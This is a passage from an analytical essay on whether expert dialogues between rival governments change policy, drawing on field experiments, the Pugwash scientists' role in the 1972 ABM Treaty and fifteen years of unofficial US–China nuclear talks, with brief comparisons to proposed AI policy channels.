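That experiment measured beliefs within minutes, while the other measured what governments did. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors who were going to a convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session, where a presenter described trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had increased payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town sent such letters.

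In the control group, 32% of municipalities adopted the letters. Attending the session raised the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points. Since 37.9% of the invited mayors came, an invitation raised it by about 4 points on average. The mayors' tax officials also came to think better of the letters, although they had not been invited. Knowledge thus spread from the person who attended to the office that had to use it, which is a modest example of what Haas's theory of expert communities requires.

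The session may have worked partly by reminding mayors that tax collection mattered. The researchers found no rise in the use of another common tax policy, which counts against that explanation. They also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. If the mayors were responding mainly to advice, a scientific assessment that only described the evidence would have less effect.

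Reminder letters are also unusually easy to adopt. They cost little, few people object to them, and a town that sends them collects more tax whatever its neighbours do. By contrast, a country that delays a powerful AI model bears the losses itself and may gain little if its rival carries on. The trial is not evidence that a briefing could persuade a government to delay under those conditions.

Some useful AI measures are more like the letters. A government that requires companies to report serious incidents learns what its own firms are doing, even if no other country has such a rule. An official who hears at a meeting that another country's reporting form works well could copy it without trusting that country very much. Channels are more likely to show results on such measures than on limits to development.

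Evidence from American politicians on AI itself is thinner. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others described the organisation. The researchers then counted link clicks, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), an account of the research, describes stories as just as persuasive as expert information. However, clicks and attendance show interest, which does not establish that legislators were persuaded.

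The experiment also took place before AI became a major political issue. American policymaking on AI looked bipartisan at first, but later events cast doubt on this. That led Schiff to survey 129 state legislators in 44 states for *How new issues become polarized*, a study of how partisanship takes hold. A measure that is uncontested when experts first discuss it may be contested by the time a government is ready to adopt it.

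### Meeting people from the other side

Dialogues are also supposed to change how participants regard one another. The contact hypothesis, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s, holds that contact with members of another group reduces prejudice when people meet as equals, cooperate towards a common goal and have the backing of their communities' authorities.

Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, tested this among people with strong reasons for distrust. The Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes in 2014, and many believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa organised football leagues for 42 amateur Christian teams in two northern Iraqi cities. She randomly assigned each team three extra players for a two-month season, either Muslims or fellow Christians. The Muslim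 players had also fled the Islamic State. She had results for between 183 and 459 Christian players, depending on the question.

Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely than those without to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, and 13 points more likely to say they would join a mixed team the next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week. This training extended beyond existing friends, since 15% of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

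Outside football, Mousa found that players with Muslim teammates were not detectably more likely to attend a mixed dinner, or to use a voucher at a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, a 40-minute drive away. Nor were they detectably more comfortable about having Muslim neighbours or less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for Christians' suffering. They did agree more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary, but this belief didn't carry over into how they treated strangers.

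A study from Sri Lanka is more encouraging. *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (Malhotra and Liyanage, 2005) compared people who had attended a four-day peace workshop with two control groups. A year later, the participants still felt more empathy towards members of the other ethnic group and gave more money to help poor children from that group, who were presumably strangers to them.

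The Iraqi players could also donate their $1 survey payment, either to a Christian organisation or to a neutral charity that helped Muslims too. Having Muslim teammates had no detectable effect on their choice. The two studies therefore suggest different answers about whether goodwill extends to strangers. A peace workshop is explicitly about the conflict, which may encourage participants to think about the other group as a whole, whereas a football season gives players little reason to. The donations also differed in meaning, because choosing the Christian organisation need not reflect hostility to anyone.

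In contact programs, making a friend from the other side may matter more than simply attending. Medical Xpress' *Could summer camp be the key to world peace?* (2014) reported on research by Jane Risen and Juliana Schroeder at Seeds of Peace, a three-week camp in Maine for teenagers from conflict regions. The researchers followed three groups of campers, including Israelis and Palestinians, and found that a close relationship with someone from the other side predicted later attitudes. But the campers chose their own friends, so those who were already more open may have been more likely to make friends across the divide.

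### How far the findings reach

None of these studies involved senior officials of rival powers. The participants closest in rank were Pakistan's deputy ministers, in the randomised trial *Training Effective Altruism* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2022). Training in the practical value of empathy raised measures of altruism, cooperation and teamwork by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations. Visits to orphanages, volunteering in poor schools and blood donations roughly doubled. Such training can evidently influence senior officials, but these deputy ministers all served one government, and donating blood did not require them to concede anything to a rival.

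The presenters in the consensus and briefing trials also had an easier task than a foreign scientist would. The Brazilian mayors were at a convention run by their own national association, and the presenter had no obvious reason to deceive them. Officials from rival powers have to discount what they hear from each other, as in the cheap-talk model, so the Brazilian effect is probably closer to the largest effect a briefing between them could have than to the usual one. The Brazilian result is most useful for predicting what happens when a domestic expert attends the dialogue and then briefs her own government, because she avoids some of this discount.

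Contact between officials also differs because a diplomat who likes his counterpart still has to follow instructions, whereas a footballer can decide for himself whom to train with. Goodwill could plausibly affect the decisions a diplomat is free to make, such as whether to answer a call at night or how to read an ambiguous message, but it is much less likely to change a president's decision.

Goodwill failed to spread in Iraq even though Mousa had arranged nearly ideal conditions, so the result deserves some weight. Few dialogues between rivals give participants a shared goal as clear as winning a match. Her players had been through a war, though, and most American and Chinese scientists have no comparable injury to forgive, so trust might spread more easily among them. Still, a sponsor shouldn't assume that trust between two delegates will pass to a successor who has never attended. Bringing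 the successor to a few meetings before the older delegate retires seems an easy precaution, since goodwill in Iraq did extend to Muslims on other teams in the same league.

The trials are least informative about how long the effects last. The Brazilian researchers measured effects up to two years later, the Sri Lankan researchers after one year and Mousa after six months, while supporters of the AI channels hope for benefits over decades. None of the three trials tested whether the effects would survive a new crisis between the groups or governments involved.

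## Cold War scientists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Evidence about whether dialogue changes the decisions of senior officials in rival powers has to come from history rather than randomised trials. The best-documented case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. American scientists had argued for such a limit for years in private meetings with Soviet colleagues, and several scholars think those meetings changed Soviet policy.

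### The scientists' meetings

In July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London in which eleven scientists, including Albert Einstein, called for an end to the arms race and urged scientists to confer. Two years later, a businessman paid for 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meeting became the first of the Pugwash Conferences. By 1967, some 430 scientists had attended at least one, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). The organisers invited the participants and hoped they would quietly pass ideas to their own governments.

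Both governments tried to steer the conferences. Before sending a delegation to a 1960 meeting on nuclear tests, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences put the proposal to the Communist Party's Central Committee. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites the letter from the committee's archive. The US State Department for a time barred advisers to the government's arms control agency from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*).

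Large conferences are poorly suited to settling technical arguments. Participants at the 1960 conference in Moscow proposed a smaller Soviet-American study group on arms control, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, thinks the scientists could not have had much political effect without such a group.

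Scientists had already tried to help with a ban on nuclear tests, with mixed results. In the summer of 1958, British, American and Soviet experts met in Geneva at their governments' request and agreed on a network of monitoring stations. Diplomats took over in October, and the American side immediately presented new evidence that the network might have to be larger. The physicist Frank von Hippel reports in *Arms Control Physics* that Soviet officials found it hard to believe that science alone had changed the American position.

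Early in 1960, Joseph Rotblat of Pugwash proposed a meeting of scientists to help resolve the disagreement. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hardest to detect. Some historians credit Pugwash with ideas behind the treaty, but governments reached it by setting aside the problem of detecting underground tests, which the experts had failed to settle.

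### Why a shield could be dangerous

American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that building more anti-ballistic missiles would make both countries less safe, even though building them looks harmless because they destroy incoming warheads.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 700 of the victim's. If the attacker has no defences, the victim can still hit it with the remaining 300, which should be enough to deter anyone. If the attacker can intercept 250 of them, only 50 get through, and starting a war begins to look survivable.

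The threatened side won't accept that position. To be sure of landing 300 warheads again, it needs 550 to survive an attack. If 30% survive, it has to own about 1,830. Its rival then faces a much larger force and has a reason to build more missiles, more defences or both. Decoys that the defence can't distinguish from warheads might do the same job more cheaply. Either way, the defence gives little lasting protection.

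Defences also make a crisis more dangerous. When neither side has them, a government that fires first still expects 300 warheads in reply. With defences on both sides, it expects 50 if it fires first and far more if it waits, so each frightened government has a stronger reason to fire first. These calculations depend on what each side believes a defence can do, so even a poor system could start an arms race if the rival overestimated it.

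### From rejection to agreement

Soviet scientists did not accept this reasoning at first. Their armed forces planned to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming, so the idea of preserving each side's ability to retaliate was unfamiliar. In January 1964, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical. He became more sympathetic later that year after further informal meetings. Two Americans who knew him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind.

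Von Hippel writes that Lev Artsimovich, who ran Soviet research on nuclear fusion, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, then helped persuade the Soviet government to change its position.

Soviet leaders took years to accept limits on missile defences. At a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued against such defences to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the argument. At a Pugwash conference the same year, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits while a military official in his own delegation spoke against them. Soviet leaders learned of the dispute, and in December Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group.

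Official negotiations began in 1969, and the two governments signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, together with an agreement on offensive missiles. Each side could keep two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974, they cut this to one site each. By then the Soviet government was using the American scientists' argument, in public and in private, to explain why it favoured limits.

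### Did the talks change Soviet policy?

Evangelista made the fullest case for the scientists' influence in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, after working in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. Abrams (2001), in a review of the same title, praises him for comparing the scientists' role with other explanations.

One of the best documents quoted in Evangelista (2023), *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, is a report that Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote for the Academy in September 1972. He claimed that governments had used several Pugwash proposals "in working out international agreements and treaties". He listed six of these, including the ABM Treaty, the 1963 test ban and the ban on biological weapons.

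However, as Evangelista and colleagues point out, Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued support from the state. He had reason to claim credit, just as the organisers of a dialogue do today when they report to a funder, so his report is weak evidence that the treaty depended on Pugwash. But his readers at the Academy were well placed to notice an outright invention, which makes the report decent evidence that Soviet insiders took Pugwash seriously.

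Better evidence would be a record of a scientist making the argument to a Soviet leader who then changed his position. Evangelista found very little such evidence. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of notes on a conversation with him, records that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. This doesn't weaken his case much, since Soviet leaders took advice in secret and much of it may have been oral. Without such records, his case rests on opportunity and timing. The scientists knew the leaders or people close to them, they had come to oppose missile defences, and the leaders adopted the argument in the same years.

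Kubbig goes further, crediting the Americans with bringing about a "radical change" in Moscow's position. He attributes their success to raising the subject at the right moment, building lasting networks and looking for shared interests. He also regards the scientists as an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

There are several other explanations for the Soviet decision:

- **Cost.** The arms race weighed more heavily on the smaller Soviet economy.
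- **Technical failure.** Soviet missile defence projects had gone badly, and some internal assessments judged the technology unworkable.
- **American bargaining.** American officials made the same argument before and during the negotiations, so Soviet leaders would have heard it without Pugwash.
- **Domestic politics.** Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Kosygin both wanted an arms control success.

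Evangelista himself includes cost among the conditions that favoured cooperation, along with the rough equality of the two nuclear forces. American bargaining is especially hard to separate from the scientists' influence, because the same people had shaped both. Around 1960, Doty attended an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT with Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, who both later served as national security adviser. The seminar's ideas could reach Moscow through scientists or diplomats.

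Kosygin's refusal in 1967 suggests that an American official's argument wasn't enough to persuade him. Soviet scientists may have been more persuasive because they had no obvious reason to mislead their own government. But Kosygin could also have changed his mind because the technology kept performing poorly or because the Americans offered a better deal.

How much the scientists' talks mattered depends on what Soviet leaders believed about their own defences when they negotiated. If all their advisers thought the technology hopeless, the leaders gave up almost nothing by accepting a ban and would probably have signed regardless of what the scientists said. If some advisers still hoped for a working shield, the leaders needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists had supplied one. The surviving evidence doesn't show which was true, and it seems fair to treat the two as about equally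 likely. If so, it is too strong to say that the talks caused the treaty. They probably made it more likely, when the leaders already had other reasons to want it.

Historians have since become more cautious about Pugwash as a whole. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, distinguish direct influence on government policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. Many of the relevant records remain classified, and participants or people close to them wrote several of the earlier histories. The essays they introduce also examine how governments influenced Pugwash. China's government, for example, controlled its delegation closely and used it to pursue state interests. Dialogues can therefore spread a government's position to foreign scientists as well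 as bring those scientists' ideas home.

The treaty's direct effects were also modest for such a famous agreement. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been close to building a defense against a full attack. The treaty was probably more valuable as the two rivals' first major agreement to limit their nuclear arsenals, and for giving them a common vocabulary for later agreements.

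### The paradox of state strength

The Soviet state controlled who could travel and what they could say, yet it may have been easier for scientists to influence than the US government. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista explains this by comparing the Soviet Union before and after its political system opened up in 1989. After the opening, supporters of disarmament could promote their policies more freely but were less effective in getting the government to carry them out.

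In a centralised state, few people can reach the leader, but once convinced, the leader can impose a decision. In an open system, many more people can speak, including opponents of any proposal, and more institutions share the power to decide. Evangelista notes that Soviet scientists had privileged access because their leaders respected them, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have such access, or whether China's leaders could overrule the security establishment.

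So it matters a great deal who attends from a centralised state. A well-connected delegate may achieve more in such a state than many open letters would in a democracy, but can quickly lose that influence if the leader loses power or the delegate falls out of favour.

### Old contacts and a new project

The 1986 project to monitor Soviet nuclear tests shows more clearly how earlier contacts can become useful. It began with a dispute over missile defence. In March 1983, President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles obsolete. A few months later, according to von Hippel (2013), a group of Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence. The Soviet scientists recalled that Americans had persuaded senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such defences were futile and dangerous.

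Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, drafted the reply, which said the federation's view had not changed. Stone had travelled to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for the ABM Treaty. An invitation followed the reply, and that November a small American group including Stone and von Hippel flew to Moscow.

Their host was Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had succeeded Artsimovich and Millionshchikov in their posts. The Americans didn't know that he was also an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. That summer, Gorbachev announced that he would stop nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt.

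Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private group might do the monitoring. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, had a similar idea, but the Soviet foreign ministry turned it down. Von Hippel recounts that the NRDC's Thomas Cochran was ready to give up until Stone suggested going through the Academy of Sciences instead. Soviet scientists responded well at a meeting in Virginia in March 1986, and a workshop in Moscow in May produced an agreement. By July, American seismologists were recording data about 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

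The speed mattered because many members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, disliked letting foreigners in while the United States gave nothing in return. When Gorbachev asked whether the project should go ahead, Velikhov told him that the Americans had already arrived. Von Hippel heard this story from Velikhov, and it may be embellished.

The project showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil, which American officials had long doubted. In Washington, supporters of a test ban had to work through Congress for years. The House of Representatives called for a joint halt if the Soviet Union accepted inspections, but two administrations resisted. In 1992, Congress attached limits on testing to a spending bill, and President George H. W. Bush did not veto it. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since that September. The monitoring project removed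 one objection, though the end of the Cold War surely did more to change the politics.

This case is stronger evidence of transfer than the ABM Treaty. The foreign ministry had refused the plan, but the scientists found another route and the stations were installed. Von Hippel took part and admired the people involved, but the main events were public.

It is less clear that old friendships made it possible. Von Hippel and Velikhov had met only in 1983. Stone was the main personal link to the 1960s, and the other surviving links were organisations, offices and the memory of an argument. Ordinary science also helped. Velikhov and his colleague Roald Sagdeev came from fusion research, where East-West cooperation had gone furthest, according to an American Physical Society newsletter, APS (1996).

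The argument had lasted, and Soviet scientists who had learned it from Americans now used it to advise Gorbachev against copying Reagan's programme. They recommended cheap countermeasures instead, and over the next few years he phased out most of the equivalent Soviet programmes. Von Hippel judged that the Soviet scientists had a negligible direct effect on the American debate.

### How long it lasted

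Pugwash survived despite suspicion from both sides. In 1961, a US Senate subcommittee published a hostile staff analysis of it, and critics called it a communist front. Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism. Its leaders protected it by inviting Western scientists from across the political spectrum, some with ties to government, and by using the word "peace" carefully, because many in the West associated it with Soviet propaganda. Kraft and Sachse add that claims of neutrality did little to satisfy the critics. Money was often short, but Pugwash still holds conferences.

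The network remained useful after the Soviet collapse. The Federation of American Scientists and the NRDC brought Russians to a meeting in Washington and invited the man who had proposed turning uranium from weapons into reactor fuel. He recalls in APS (1998) that American officials had given the idea a largely bureaucratic response.

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. By then the United States was far stronger than Russia and wanted to build missile defences. The shared understanding of the 1960s was not enough to keep a powerful state to a limit that its leaders no longer wanted. Kubbig had warned in 1996 that American policy was putting the treaty's achievements in grave danger, and noted that Pugwash had mentioned missile defence only in passing in recent years. Scientists apparently have to persuade each new generation of officials.

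### The trouble with choosing a success

Scholars study the ABM Treaty because it looks like a success. Process tracing suits such a case because it can show how influence spreads. Here it supports a sequence in which scientists met repeatedly, some changed their minds, and those with access to policymakers took the argument home. At Pugwash, the Soviet participants adopted an idea that Americans had already developed rather than inventing a compromise, the purpose often assumed for dialogues.

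This is a single case of expert influence, so tracing it can't show that the treaty depended on the sequence, or how often the sequence occurs.

Comparison helps with both problems. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista describes plans to compare issues where foreign scientists were active with issues where they weren't, and to include cases where Soviet policy did not become more moderate. This is a better design than relying on a single case, although scientists may choose to work on issues where they already see a chance of success.

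A funder might accept poor odds, because one dialogue that helps prevent a nuclear war would outweigh many failures. But a success rate of one in twenty would justify far more spending than one in two thousand, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

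## Fifteen years of unofficial US–China nuclear talks

Americans and Chinese held unofficial nuclear talks from 2004 to 2019. The talks led to no agreement between the two governments, which makes them a useful comparison with the ABM Treaty. They are also the closest precedent for the AI dialogues because they involved the same two countries.

The participants' own review, *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), came from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. It has four authors: Brad Roberts and Lewis Dunn, both former US officials; Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general; and Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University.

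### Growth and decline

The talks grew out of failed attempts at official ones. Presidents Clinton and Jiang agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China was reluctant to follow through. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary from 2001, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" each other, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency agreed to pay for unofficial meetings. It spent about $5 million on 22 of them, or roughly $230,000 each. Half took place in Beijing and half in Hawaii, a less formal setting where both delegations had jet lag.

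The first meeting, in Beijing in April 2004, brought together 29 people who presented formal papers and took questions. The Beijing round met every second year until 2009, then about once a year, and grew to more than 80 participants. The Chinese side came to include serving generals, ambassadors and weapons scientists. Officers from China's nuclear missile force at first sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, but later presented papers. The Americans brought retired four-star commanders and serving officials from three departments. Between meetings, the sponsor paid for studies of questions that had come up, so the next round had something new to discuss. The two sides also simulated crises, and found they could speak more freely when the game involved fictitious countries, or India and Pakistan.

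After 2017 the series declined. China postponed the 2018 Beijing round, citing American sanctions on the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. According to Yao, visas became harder to get and several Chinese participants were harassed at American airports. The missile force sent nobody to the last Hawaii round, in 2019. The American sponsor gave the Chinese side until March 2020 to schedule another meeting in Beijing, and ended the series when the Chinese side didn't schedule one.

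The Americans' main complaint was that China would not agree to official talks. For years, Chinese delegates said that conditions were not ripe. Later, as Santoro and Gromoll recount, they began to say that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. An unofficial channel can give a reluctant government an excuse to avoid the official one. American delegates had warned that they might stop the unofficial talks, and Roberts says Washington felt it had to carry out the threat. Other reasons for stopping were that each meeting was producing fewer new insights and that the agency wanted the money for dialogues with allies.

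Ending the unofficial series did not quickly persuade China to commit to official talks. The two governments held official arms control talks in November 2023, but *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reported no specific result and no date for another meeting. China suspended official talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### What each side learned

Many Americans had thought China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first was just a slogan. In 2008, Chinese participants told them about a high-level review of whether to keep it. Party leaders had decided to keep the promise and to improve the quality of their small nuclear force before considering any large increase in its size. The Americans learned that China had a worked-out strategy and that Chinese experts disagreed among themselves about it.

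Because the talks were unofficial, senior American delegates could be frank with the Chinese about why the United States would not declare that it accepted mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could still retaliate after a nuclear attack by the other. They said privately that mutual vulnerability was already a fact, whether they liked it or not. But they thought no president could say so publicly, because Congress would object and allies such as Japan would doubt American protection.

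Frankness sometimes backfired, because delegates who explained what worried their government also revealed what deterred it. The Americans were worried because China kept nuclear and non-nuclear missiles in the same places, so an attack on the non-nuclear missiles might also destroy nuclear ones and start a nuclear war. When they raised this, the Chinese replied that American concern made them more confident in the arrangement.

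Technical information did not settle the argument over missile defence either. China feared that an American system planned for South Korea would weaken China's ability to retaliate, a similar worry to the one behind the ABM Treaty. Beijing declined an official briefing on the system, but Chinese experts accepted one at the unofficial talks and asked detailed questions that suggested careful preparation. In 2017 the two sides disagreed as deeply as before.

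Some of what the Americans learned also went out of date. China had an estimated 600 nuclear warheads by 2025 and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026). Chinese experts had described a far more restrained policy in 2008. Several warned in 2017 and again in 2019 that American defences might force China to expand its arsenal, but the Americans seem to have learned the scale of the expansion from public evidence of more than a hundred new missile silos in 2021. The talks conveyed the direction of Chinese policy but not the scale of the expansion, either because the experts didn't know it or because they couldn't disclose it. The cheap-talk model predicts this kind of coarse message.

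### Four judgments of the same meetings

Yao calls the talks successful and considers 2009 to 2017 their best years. She credits the talks with building trust and improving the advice that both governments received. Roberts also calls them a success, but he thinks their limits were already becoming clear in 2009. By then the participants had compiled a long list of each country's misperceptions of the other, but had found that the leaders showed little interest in correcting them.

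The two authors probably differ because their sides wanted different things. The Chinese valued having a group of experts who could explain American policy to their leaders, and every meeting helped with that. The Americans increasingly wanted official talks and saw each year without them as a failure. At a workshop held for the review in September 2020, Chinese participants complained that the hope for official talks was unrealistic and had hindered a useful channel. They also blamed the decline on the Trump administration's combative approach, while the Americans blamed repetition and grievances that had built up over years.

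Li Bin objects that the Americans treated openness about nuclear forces as a goal, whereas he regards it only as a means to stability. A country with a small arsenal has good reason for secrecy, because an attacker can't destroy weapons it can't find. One Chinese delegate compared American requests for information to a guest asking to look in the bedroom closets. Li proposes that the United States promise not to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and that China promise not to seek an arsenal as large as America's. This would give each side the assurance it most wanted, although neither could easily verify the other's promise.

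Dunn is the most critical of the four. He writes that nearly two decades of dialogue did too little to stop the slide towards confrontation, and that participants kept returning to old complaints instead of building on the previous meeting. It seems unfair to expect one or two meetings a year to rescue the relationship. His complaint about repetition is more damaging, because the organisers could have reduced it. But Roberts notes that some repetition came from briefing newcomers, which any dialogue must do to outlast its founders.

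### Advice that leaders didn't take

The unofficial talks persuaded many Chinese experts that official talks were a good idea. After Presidents Obama and Xi met in California in 2013, many said they would recommend official talks to Beijing. Roberts reports that the Communist Party rejected what looked like the unanimous advice of its own experts. One Chinese participant told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

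The Soviet scientists of the 1960s were apparently more successful. The Chinese case shows the other side of Evangelista's argument about centralised states, since a leadership that isn't convinced can ignore an entire profession. The Chinese delegations included generals and senior diplomats, so lack of access was not the problem.

Alternatively, the Chinese experts may have exaggerated their enthusiasm to please their American colleagues, or meant different things by it. Roberts suspects that some wanted official talks mainly as a platform for criticising American policy. If so, the experts agreed less than they appeared to, so the leaders had less to reject.

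American leaders weren't much more receptive. Roberts lists informing US policy as one of the talks' achievements, but he also writes that US policy did not adapt to what the participants had learned. Both can be true if officials understood China better and then made the same choices. His list of achievements includes no specific decision by either government, so on this evidence the talks fail the test of whether anyone used their output.

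### How far to trust the participants

Nearly everything known about the talks comes from people who attended them. Several of them also organised the talks, which gave them good reason to see the talks as worthwhile. Roberts helped run the series for a time, and David Santoro did so for longer. Santoro now heads the Pacific Forum, the Honolulu institute that was the main American organiser.

Their testimony is most convincing where it goes against that interest, as when Roberts admits that neither government acted on what its experts had learned. It is also more credible because Chinese and American participants describe much the same rise and decline, even though they disagree about the cause. They are less reliable on details. Yao puts the last Hawaii meeting in June 2019, while Santoro and Gromoll put it in May and mention a round in Washington that the Livermore review leaves out. These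 discrepancies don't matter much, but a difference in tone might matter more. Yao says the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use policy was genuine, whereas Santoro and Gromoll say the Americans gave it little weight because nobody could verify it.

Reports from the time provide a partial check on the later reviews. Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro subtitled their 2015 report, *US-China Strategic Nuclear Relations*, "Time to Move to Track-1 Dialogue", and called their 2019 report on the eleventh Beijing round *Check your expectations*. The organisers therefore did not invent their frustration later to explain why the talks ended. But they wrote both these reports and one of the reviews, so the reports are a better check on their memory than on their bias.

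Participants can't know how leaders would have behaved without the talks. Santoro himself has become more doubtful. In 2020, he and Gromoll expected the relationships formed at the talks to endure, but Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, called it "most certainly unanswerable" whether the meetings had moved the governments towards official talks or had been talking shops. He noted that American and Russian experts had known one another for decades and had neither prevented nor limited the collapse of relations between their countries. "Unanswerable" may be too strong, because Chinese archives could one day settle some of the question, as Soviet archives partly did for the ABM Treaty. For now, participants' accounts are good evidence of what people said and understood at the meetings, but not of whether the meetings had any wider effect.

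### Other channels between the same countries

Yao and Roberts also describe several other nuclear channels between the two countries, which lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Channel | American sponsor | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control dialogue between American and Chinese scientists | National Academies | From 1988 | Still meeting in 2020 |
| Exchanges between weapons laboratories | Departments of State and Energy | 1996–1998 | Halted amid charges of spying |
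| Arms control conference in Monterey, California | Department of State | 1998–2016 | Ended after 18 years |
| Official nuclear talks between defence ministries | Department of Defense | 2008 | One meeting |
| Beijing and Hawaii talks | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | 2004–2019 | Sponsor withdrew |

The official channel was the most fragile. In 2008, the ministries agreed on a second meeting, which fell through when the United States announced an arms sale to Taiwan. Similar sales caused angry speeches at the unofficial talks, but the talks usually went ahead without much delay. They continued when President Obama succeeded President Bush, but ended after President Trump took office.

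The laboratory exchanges ended worst. American and Chinese weapons scientists had begun to cooperate on arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The American side stopped the programme in 1998 amid a House of Representatives committee's accusations of technology theft, which the committee set out in the Cox Report of 1999. Years later, at the Beijing and Hawaii talks, Chinese experts still cited the affair as proof that working-level cooperation can do harm if leaders don't trust each other. A failed channel can thus make the next one harder. The danger is probably greatest for joint technical work, because scientists who handle sensitive methods together are easier to accuse of theft than people who discuss policy. American and Chinese institutes that wanted to test AI models together would face the same suspicion.

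The dialogue between a committee of the US National Academies and the Chinese Scientist Group on Arms Control has lasted longest. In 2008 it produced an English–Chinese glossary of nuclear terms, which people who never attended a meeting can use. The five officially recognised nuclear powers later compiled their own glossary under Chinese leadership. Santoro calls this a similar effort, but that does not show that the first glossary led to the second. The dialogue may have lasted because the National Academies are a permanent institution with their own reasons to hold it. The Beijing and Hawaii talks, by contrast, depended on a defence agency that wanted something the other side refused to give.

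### The balloon call

In February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said that it immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Chinese Defense Minister Wei Fenghe, but that Beijing declined. China's defense ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

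People who had attended the nuclear talks had reason to expect this. American delegates used to argue that practical cooperation at lower levels builds confidence that eventually reaches the leaders. Chinese delegates held that confidence has to start with the leaders. On that view, a telephone call is a product of good relations, and refusing one registers a complaint. Chinese delegates had also been so uncomfortable with crisis management that they at first kept it off the agenda.

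The nuclear talks had been suspended for more than three years by then, so the incident was not a fair test of them. But it shows that a government may leave a call unanswered even when it knows who is calling and why, a risk that also applies to the AI incident channel agreed in 2026.

### What came back

Unofficial nuclear talks resumed in Shanghai in March 2024. Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024) treated them as a continuation of the earlier series. Two American delegates said the Chinese side had assured them that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. According to Reuters' *US confirms informal nuclear talks with China* (2024), the US State Department said such meetings could not replace formal talks. This had been the American position all along.

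Several people and organisations from the old series are still involved:

- Santoro's Pacific Forum runs a track two dialogue with China, which he discussed at a Tokyo roundtable in January 2026, according to JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026).
- The Chinese foundation that organised the Beijing rounds held its fifteenth annual security dialogue with another American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, in October 2025.
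- The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which helped to organise both the old talks and the 2020 review, co-hosted a meeting on nuclear security in July 2026 with NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks.

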